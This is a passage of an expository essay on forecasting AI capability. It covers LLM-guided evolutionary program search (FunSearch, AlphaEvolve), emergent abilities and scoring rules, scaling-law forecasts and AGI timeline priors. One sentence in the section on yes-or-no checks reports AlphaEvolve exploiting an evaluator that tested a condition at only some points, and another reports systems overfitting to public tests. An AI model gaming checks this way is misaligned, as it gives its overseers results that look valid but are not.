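Most random changes to a program have no effect or make it worse. Newer evolutionary systems use a language model to write the changes, so each attempt is more likely to be useful. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, FunSearch, and applies it to open mathematical problems. FunSearch gives the model two earlier programs, ordered by score, and the model writes a new one for the evaluator to score. The published results took about a million attempts.

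One of the problems given to FunSearch was to find a large *cap set*, a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. The score was the number of points, so the operators could see improvement long before FunSearch set a record. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before.

Only four of 140 experiments reached 512. At that rate, a team that ran ten experiments would have a 75% chance of no successes. On a related problem, 60% of experiments found a complete solution. A graded score measures how far a run has come, but the chance that it will go further can still vary widely between problems.

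FunSearch also uses its scores to decide which lines of search to continue. It keeps several separate groups of programs. Every four hours, it deletes the half of the groups whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving group. This saves effort if current scores predict later ones, but with a deceptive objective, FunSearch could delete the group closest to a solution.

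Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Openly available systems now do similar work, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

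### Turning a target into a graded score

AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method, from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving programs that search for multiplication methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and returned both the lowest number of multiplications and how often the program reached it. The frequency distinguishes programs with the same lowest number, so a program that reaches 49 in nine of ten attempts can score higher than one that reaches it once, even though neither has found 48.

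Other targets can be made continuous. One of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders, unlike a count of touching pairs, gives credit for bringing two cylinders closer together, and it made the search faster and more successful. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each program ran for about five hours and produced an upper bound on the exponent that describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. Even a small reduction in the bound counted as progress.

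Detailed feedback improved program search in an experiment on numerical methods for simulations, reported in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026). A language model wrote acceptable programs 55% of the time when it received full measurements of earlier programs, and 27% of the time when it received only information about their structure. Random search succeeded 13% of the time. The advantage apparently did not come from repairing individual failures, because after a failed program, attempts to fix it succeeded about as often (20 of 42) as fresh attempts (25 of 55).

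Designing a good score can take a lot of human work. The mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems usually set up each one within a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. During those months, a poor score could mean either that the problem was too hard or that the reward was wrong.

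### What best-score curves look like

The usual graph of an evolutionary search shows the best score so far, which can only rise or stay flat. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems. They call the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". Most rounds went into programs that contributed nothing to the final best one, whose line of descent from the starting program had a median length of only four to six steps.

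Flat stretches in the score are hard to interpret even when runs have identical settings. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes ten such runs. Some improved smoothly, while others stopped improving early and stayed at a low score for the rest of a budget of 512. In a stuck run, every change the language model proposed was either invalid or worse than the current best program.

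The level at which a score becomes flat may indicate why a search is failing. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) used evolution to improve a language model's programs for visual puzzles, and found four more correct solutions, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. Some came after small steps and others after a sudden jump from a plateau. For the runs that failed, the paper suggests that a low, flat score probably means the available programming operations cannot express the rule, while a high, flat score may mean the search is stuck near a wrong answer. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the runs had failed and have not been tested as a way to predict which flat runs will succeed.

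A plateau can also end because the search gets new information. AlphaEvolve had stopped improving on a problem about sets of points in finite grids. When the researchers told it that a much better construction was possible, without explaining how to build one, it immediately found better constructions and eventually matched the known result. Someone who saw only the results from before the hint could have mistaken the plateau for the system's limit.

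Pelleriti and colleagues found a way to detect some progress that does not show in the best score. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of the programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program did at least as well as the original run's final best. In one geometry problem, the run ended with a score of 0.521, but an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886 after tuning, because it already had the right structure and only its numbers were poorly chosen. This tuning needs the evaluator but not the solution, so it could measure progress during a search, though Pelleriti and colleagues used it only to explain past runs.

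They also replayed 36 breakthroughs by giving a language model each saved prompt ten times. The new programs recovered a median of 76% of the original score. This figure doesn't show how much of the *improvement* returned, so it isn't enough to conclude that breakthroughs are repeatable. If a program's parent already had 75% of its score, recovering 76% means losing almost the whole gain. In one example, the replays recovered 96% of the score by going back to something like the parent program.

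A rising curve can also be misleading. On programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs with private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, adapting to the public tests in ways that did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

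### Problems with only a yes-or-no check

Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that FunSearch works best when the evaluator can measure improvement rather than only report success or failure. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to score a partial proof. By contrast, a candidate solution to a logic puzzle with many conditions can be scored by how many it satisfies.

With only a yes-or-no check, selection cannot rank failed candidates against each other, so the search becomes repeated guessing by the language model. It can still succeed if the guesses are good enough, but until one passes, the operators can report only how many attempts have failed.

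One way around this is to count violations, much as RadonBench counts flaws. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes a search for a formula whose value decreases as a certain geometric procedure runs. The researchers recorded how many times each candidate broke the rules at each stage. Even a count of zero would only show that the formula worked on the cases tested, so a mathematician would still have to prove it.

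A partial score can also fail to show whether a solution exists. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) searched directly for ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, using gradient training from random starting points. Exact methods with 48 and 49 multiplications were already known, but none of the 400 runs with 48 found one. As the number of multiplications allowed rose from 46 to 49, one at a time, the average partial score changed by 0.83, 0.85 and 0.62, with no break at 48 or 49, where solutions were known to exist.

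Near-misses are an especially unreliable sign of progress in this problem. A method with 46 multiplications can approximate the correct product as closely as desired, but the shortest known exact method used 48. A search could therefore reduce its error almost to zero without getting closer to an exact solution.

Approximate checks also create loopholes. In the study of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited an evaluator that tested a condition at only some points, finding constructions that passed the test but broke the condition elsewhere. The researchers concluded that such searches need carefully designed evaluators. Proving that a construction works in every case was a separate task. For one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve used a graded score to find a construction, and this was the only stage that produced a progress curve. Two other systems handled the proof: Deep Think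 wrote it, and AlphaProof turned it into one that a computer could check.

These systems have had their published successes mainly on problems that already have a useful score. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records for fitting circles into a shape, for a total of $28, and cites detailed feedback as one reason. On a different kind of optimisation problem, the same system failed in 75% of its attempts to write a program. The applications in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) include shorter delivery routes, fewer errors in reading DNA and faster training of a bank's model, and in each case the operators could measure small improvements from the start.

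## Predicting what larger models will do from smaller ones

Shah expected a $100 million search to reveal roughly what a $1 billion search would find. Researchers can test this idea on language models, because developers usually train a series of smaller models before they pay for a large one. If abilities grow steadily with size, developers can use the smaller models to anticipate what the large one will be able to do.

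In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent exceptions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models had it, and said such abilities could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. On an arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models with up to about seven billion parameters scored close to zero, and the model with 13 billion did clearly better.

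### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. For example, a rule called *exact match* gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its exact-match score is *p*¹⁰.

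| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The rise in per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 is the largest, but it adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. Across model sizes, as with Huang and colleagues' long problems, steady improvement on each token can look like a plateau followed by a jump.

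Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and most of the suddenness disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the right option highest. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with strict rules. The image result shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that one produced any particular jump in a language model.

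Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match might hide gradual improvement, so they and Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed mainly about how much this effect explains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites Schaeffer and colleagues' own figures, which leave about 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with the sharpest jumps unexplained.

The reply also leaves the forecaster's problem mostly unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures after the larger models existed, but a forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand and predict its value at a size nobody has trained. A small error in that prediction can greatly change the predicted task score. Suppose a task needs 100 correct tokens, and a forecaster predicts an accuracy of 0.93 per token when the true figure is 0.96. The predicted exact-match score is 0.07% and the real one is 1.7%, about 24 times as high. This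 calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but in real answers one wrong token often leads to others.

A strict scoring rule is sometimes appropriate. A computer program with one wrong token may not run at all, so the sudden rise in the exact-match score is what matters to its user.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 1% to 2%, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.5% to 3%. The loss on the right answer has improved, yet the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of every option changes with model size.

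### What a score of zero can hide

A strict scoring rule often gives small models a score of exactly zero, which is compatible with very different abilities. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after *n* attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 attempts and about 2.3% for the 128 attempts that Sun and colleagues ran on each DELTA puzzle before training.

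The detection limit matters because forecasters need to know how far below it a model is. Suppose that success rates up to 10% rise in proportion to the computing power, or *compute*, that developers use. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts then needs 100 times as much compute to reach 10%, while one that succeeds once in a million needs 100,000 times as much. Both models will probably score zero on a test with 100 attempts.

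The simplest way to measure a low success rate is to keep sampling. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Shengding Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers until a fixed number *r* are correct. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. The typical error is about 1/√*r* of the estimate, so ten successes give an error of roughly 30%. The number of attempts needed rises quickly as success gets rarer. At a success rate of one in 100,000, ten successes take a million attempts on average.

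With this finer measurement, Hu and colleagues found that small models improved on tasks where an ordinary test would have shown no improvement. They extrapolated the trend to a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and reported that its result on a programming test came within 0.05% of the prediction. On some tasks, however, success rates rose faster than their usual formula allowed, which they called accelerated emergence. The curves for these tasks were not easy to extrapolate, even with the much finer measurement.

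Repeated sampling requires a quick and reliable way to check answers. It is also not very informative on tests where a model can guess, since picking at random from four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

If the tester already has a correct answer, the model's probability of writing it can be calculated without sampling. The model gives a probability to each token of the answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. For a ten-token answer with a probability of 1% per token, the result is 10⁻²⁰, far too small to measure by sampling. But many tasks have more than one correct answer, so a model may get better at writing working programs while becoming less likely to write the particular program the tester has.

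In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used both kinds of measurement in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful output to each of many queries. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular pattern as they tried more queries, and they used that pattern to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many. This method predicts how one finished model will behave under heavier use than was tested, but it doesn't predict what a larger model would do.

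### When models of the same size differ

All of these methods treat the success rate at a given model size as fixed. The addition experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* show why that can be wrong. The paper trained 200 models at each size, differing only in their seeds, on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. Models of the same size fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

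As models got larger, the most common score jumped sharply, and a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see a score close to the most common one. The share of models scoring above 20% and the average score of those models rose much more gradually.

An invented example shows how misleading a single series of models can be. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of models learn a skill at four increasing sizes, and that many laboratories each train one model per size. The table shows what they would find.

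| What a laboratory sees | Share of laboratories |
|---|---|
| Failure at the first size, success at the other three | 15% |
| Failure at the first two sizes, success at the last two | 34% |
| Failure at the first three sizes, success at the fourth | 23% |
| Success at some size, then failure at a larger one | 25% |
| Success at every size, or at none | 4% |

Most laboratories would report a clear threshold, but they would disagree about where it was. A laboratory that trained 20 models at the smallest size would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one success, well before the skill became common.

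Such early successes require a minimum model size. In the addition experiment, no model generalised to longer sums until the networks had at least three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, at least two attention heads per layer. The high group appeared abruptly at those sizes. Training more seeds below the minimum would not have helped, and the failures would have looked the same as those of a slightly larger model with a small chance of success.

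The two groups remained under a smoother scoring rule. The researchers scored each model by its loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes gradually as the model's probabilities change. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover these jumps, because the models in the two groups had really learned different things. A fixed threshold size doesn't explain them either, because the chance of learning the skill rose gradually.

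Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They ran each setting with 80 seeds. When 5% of the mixture was multiple-choice questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

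Much of this jump came from learning the format. Models that scored near zero were failing to give a valid answer, so their scores were almost useless as a measure of their knowledge. Resetting part of a trained model is also a poor substitute for training from scratch, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often two full training runs of a large model would end up in different groups.

In a third experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both a correct grammatical rule and a crude rule based on word order. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the crude rule. Someone extrapolating from the three-layer networks would have expected improvement and had no reason to expect that some six-layer networks would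 fail completely.

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. On a counting task, the average score across seeds fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

### Forecasts made before the larger model existed

Developers can routinely predict a large model's final pretraining loss from its size and compute, according to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories make these forecasts with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to smaller models, and use them to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. Biderman and colleagues see predicting capabilities as the open challenge, although some recent work has succeeded on particular benchmarks.

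OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. Before training finished, its researchers predicted the model's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. According to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, they took the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged these over the problems, and fitted the formula

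−(average log success rate) = *α* × *C*⁻ᵏ

where *C* is compute and *α* and *k* are constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose the left side is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. It then goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5 as compute grows by a factor of 1,000. The corresponding success rates are about 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The halving is regular enough to extrapolate, although the success rates do not rise by equal steps.

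This method cannot use a problem that the smaller models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the other predictions as almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The forecast therefore extrapolated across a large range of compute, but covered only problems that smaller models sometimes solved.

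The same report describes a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a decision by its expected value instead of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

In 2024, Meta forecast in two steps how well its largest Llama 3 model would do on a multiple-choice science test. The researchers first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from its compute, then converted this loss into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. The second step required models that already did well on the test, so nobody can fit such a curve for an ability that no model has.

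Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this kind of two-step forecast with direct ones for models that act as agents. Their intermediate measures included ratings based on human judgements and the main common factor in scores across many benchmarks. They backtested six methods, making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results. Backtesting can show that a method would have worked in the past, but researchers choose which methods to test after seeing how the field developed.

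In their 2024 paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict abilities before they appear. They used *finetuning*, additional training on examples of one task. Finetuned models start to do better than chance at a smaller size than ordinary models, and finetuning on more examples lowers that size further. Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded the size at which improvement began for each amount, and extrapolated to estimate the size at which it would begin without finetuning.

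For a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model begins to improve at a pretraining loss of 2.4 with 8,000 examples, 2.3 with 2,000 and 2.2 with 500. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the required loss falls by 0.1. If this pattern continued, a model with only about eight examples in its prompt would begin to improve at a loss of roughly 1.9.

On four standard benchmarks, the method sometimes accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That fourfold gap is smaller than the tenfold gap between Shah's two searches. The method also requires training examples for the task, and at least some of the small finetuned models must succeed. But it addresses a harder problem than the GPT-4 forecast did, because the small models may show no ability before finetuning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*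 interprets the result as a sign that smaller models may have the capacity for a task and lack only enough examples of it in their ordinary training data.

Published successes may give too favourable an impression of such forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) examined existing results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 39% of them. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. The tasks without a predictable trend did not all show sudden jumps, since a noisy test or one on which every model scores at chance also gives no usable trend. In each case, a forecaster has no reliable trend to extrapolate, and it is hard to know in advance whether a new task will have one.

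Partly trained copies of a large model sometimes predict its final behaviour better than smaller, fully trained models do. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work that found this when predicting which passages a model will memorise. Such forecasts can't be made until the expensive run has started, which was also true of Howe's forecasts within single runs.

### What loss and compute predict now

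If pretraining loss determined what a model could do, developers could forecast capabilities almost as well as they forecast loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gives some evidence that loss does determine capabilities. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on the paper's tests. On some tests, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain threshold and then improved, even under smooth scoring rules.

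The experiments with Qwen models give one reason for doubt. Across the 80 seeds, overall training loss formed a single smooth group, but loss on the multiple-choice questions formed separate groups. Models with nearly equal overall loss could therefore differ in whether they had learned the skill.

Reinforcement learning breaks the link much more clearly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan released in December 2026 for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

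| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. A forecaster who knows that a model's loss will be low can expect at least a certain level of ability, but later training may add much more.

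These comparisons are rough because, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the capability scores came from tests with different settings and the two companies measure loss on different data. The differences within OpenAI's series are still too large to ignore.

Du and colleagues' finding may still hold for models that have only been pretrained. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

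Loss can also improve faster than capability. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated to the same extent. Researchers do not agree on why. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured the loss on unseen material from its own code, so it may not reflect progress on other kinds of text. Mowshowitz adds that the sample was small.

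Compute has also become a weaker guide. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, well below most outside estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

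Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in training methods. A scaling law describes how performance changes as a developer uses more compute with the same method. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, 10²⁵ operations achieve what used to take 10²⁶, and a forecast based on the old method is wrong by a factor of ten. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but outsiders cannot predict a model's capabilities from an estimate of its compute without knowing the training method.

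Developers can also misjudge new methods if they test them only on small models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scale, but become more useful as compute grows. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that measured only the first figure might abandon the design, or adopt it and be surprised by the larger model's performance.

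Pachocki nevertheless proposes loss as a shared measure of progress between companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that loss is not connected to tests that people can act on. Another is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so the curve does not show how much improvement remains.

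OpenAI's figures illustrate the missing connection between perplexity and specific capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Pachocki now forecasts further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't specify which ones.

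## Timeline forecasts when there is no progress signal

Pachocki could extrapolate a falling curve. For many capabilities, nobody has such a curve, so a forecaster has to decide how much to infer from the lack of warning.

Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of arriving in a given year, and a warning sign appears in 20% of the years without an arrival. Out of 1,000 such years, 100 bring the capability and 900 do not. The value of a year without the sign depends on how many arrivals the sign precedes:

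| | Sign precedes 80% of arrivals | Sign precedes 20% of arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Years with an arrival but no sign | 20 | 80 |
| Years with neither | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of arrival, given no sign | 20/740 = 2.7% | 80/800 = 10% |

If the sign precedes 80% of arrivals, its absence lowers the chance of an arrival by almost three quarters. If it precedes only 20%, the sign is as common in ordinary years as before an arrival, so its absence doesn't change the chance. Someone who finds the two figures equally plausible should give a chance of 6.5%.

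People who agree about everything they have observed can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about whether progress toward it would be visible. A quiet year should reassure Shah, who expected near-misses in earlier projects, but not someone who finds Ofer's scenario likely. Howe could settle whether progress is visible for induction by training dozens of networks, but nobody can do the same for AGI because it has never arrived.

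### Forecasting from failure alone

Forecasters can avoid the dispute by ignoring warning signs and counting only the failures to build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but nothing about what existing systems can do.

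The traditional tool for forecasting without a progress signal is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year as a trial, there had been 64 failures to build AGI by 2020. Under the rule, the chance of AGI was therefore 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

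Davidson rejected this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson's alternative lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next trial is

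1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* controls how strongly failures count. A low *v* means that the forecaster began with little confidence in 1/*N* and changes it quickly. Starting from 1/100, 50 failures reduce the chance to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if it is 1, and to 1/105 if it is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

With a first-year chance of 1/300 and *v* = 1, the 70 years of failure from 1956 to 2026 lower the chance for the next year to 1/370. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of success within the decade is about 2.6%.

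The hazard rate falls in this model, but it rises for a thief who crosses off failed codes, because that thief knows how many codes there are. A thief who did not know the number of dials would take each failure as slight evidence that the lock has more dials.

But the probability falls slowly. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who starts at 1/300 never expected success within a few decades. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon, so anyone who now gives that a very low probability must have started with one.

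The starting value therefore matters most, and Davidson had to estimate it from loose comparisons:

| Comparison | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
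| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. That range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

### Years, researchers or compute

A year in which thousands of people work on AI probably brings more progress than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Each such increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

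To choose the first-trial chance, Davidson assumed that the forecast based on calendar years would be right for a field whose research total grew by 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research. The number of published AI papers, one measure of AI research, grew by about 11% a year, which implies about 2.5 times as many trials per year. The 64 years to 2020 then contain 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 contain another 40 trials. With a starting chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI in those 16 years is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or about 8%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years. For the decade after 2026, the same calculation raises the probability from 2.6% to about 5%.

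The faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances to succeed. The forecast probability still rises, because when the starting probability is low, past failures reduce it only slightly.

For compute, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to train an AI system. The result depends on how many such increases are still to come. With a starting chance of 1/300 and moderate assumptions about the value of compute relative to research, Davidson got 7% if the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson's central estimate using compute was 15%, after also considering a later starting date for serious AI research.

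So the same record of failure gives 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on which resource the forecaster thinks drives progress. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

All of these figures leave out how capable AI systems have become. Davidson did this deliberately, to get a starting point that other evidence could change. But someone who used only this method would have made the same forecast after GPT-3 as after 64 years of stagnation, provided the field had used the same resources.

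### Measuring the distance in compute

If forecasters knew how much compute AGI required, they could track progress towards it without seeing any change in what AI systems can do. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, tried to estimate that amount from biology. It combined several guesses about the compute needed, then forecast when a developer could afford it. That date comes closer as developers become able to buy more operations and as better algorithms achieve more with each one. The number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms is called *effective compute*.

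The guesses varied widely. One possible anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Davidson's figures put this at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in total, about three times the amount used to train GPT-3. Developers have since exceeded that amount without producing AGI.

The *evolution anchor*, at the other extreme, is the processing done by every nervous system in the history of animals. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, mostly tiny worms, each performing about 10⁴ operations a second. This adds up to 10⁴¹ operations in 10¹⁶ seconds.

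The evolution anchor is meant as an upper estimate. Evolution produced human intelligence through blind search, so a developer with 10⁴¹ operations could in principle repeat that search. A search that uses gradients and human insight should need fewer operations. Karnofsky defends the report on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI (such as AI that could automate much of science) by blind trial and error. But the report projects that evolution's compute will be affordable by 2100, and he would be significantly surprised if 80 years of research had found nothing better by then.

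Cotra's upper estimate includes the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A developer who reran evolution would also have to simulate what the animals saw, touched and ate, and nobody knows how detailed that simulation would have to be. Dividing 10²⁵ operations per second across the Earth's surface would provide about one graphics card's worth of computation for every 10-by-10-metre square, which may be enough for a simple world. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a whole graphics card, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁸ operations.

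Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. If only one rerun of evolution in a thousand produced intelligent animals, a developer would need about a thousand times as much compute for a good chance of success. But evolution was also wasteful, and a developer could save compute by using smaller populations and selecting directly for intelligence. These corrections barely affect Cotra's median date, because the evolution anchor carried only 10% of the weight. They matter more to someone who relies on the anchor to rule out very late dates.

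Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that human researchers find designs by understanding problems, so the amount of computation evolution used might be no guide to the amount they need. He also expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. A critic in the later debate asked what would change if the evolution anchor were 10⁶⁰ instead of roughly 10⁴³. If nothing would change, the anchor does not inform the forecast. The reply was that an upper estimate still shifts some probability to the amounts of computation below it, including those that developers will reach soon. This is reasonable, but it does not show how much probability to assign to any particular amount.

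### What the retrospective found

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors report with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Cotra predicted the growth in AI spending and the fall in the price of compute fairly well. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

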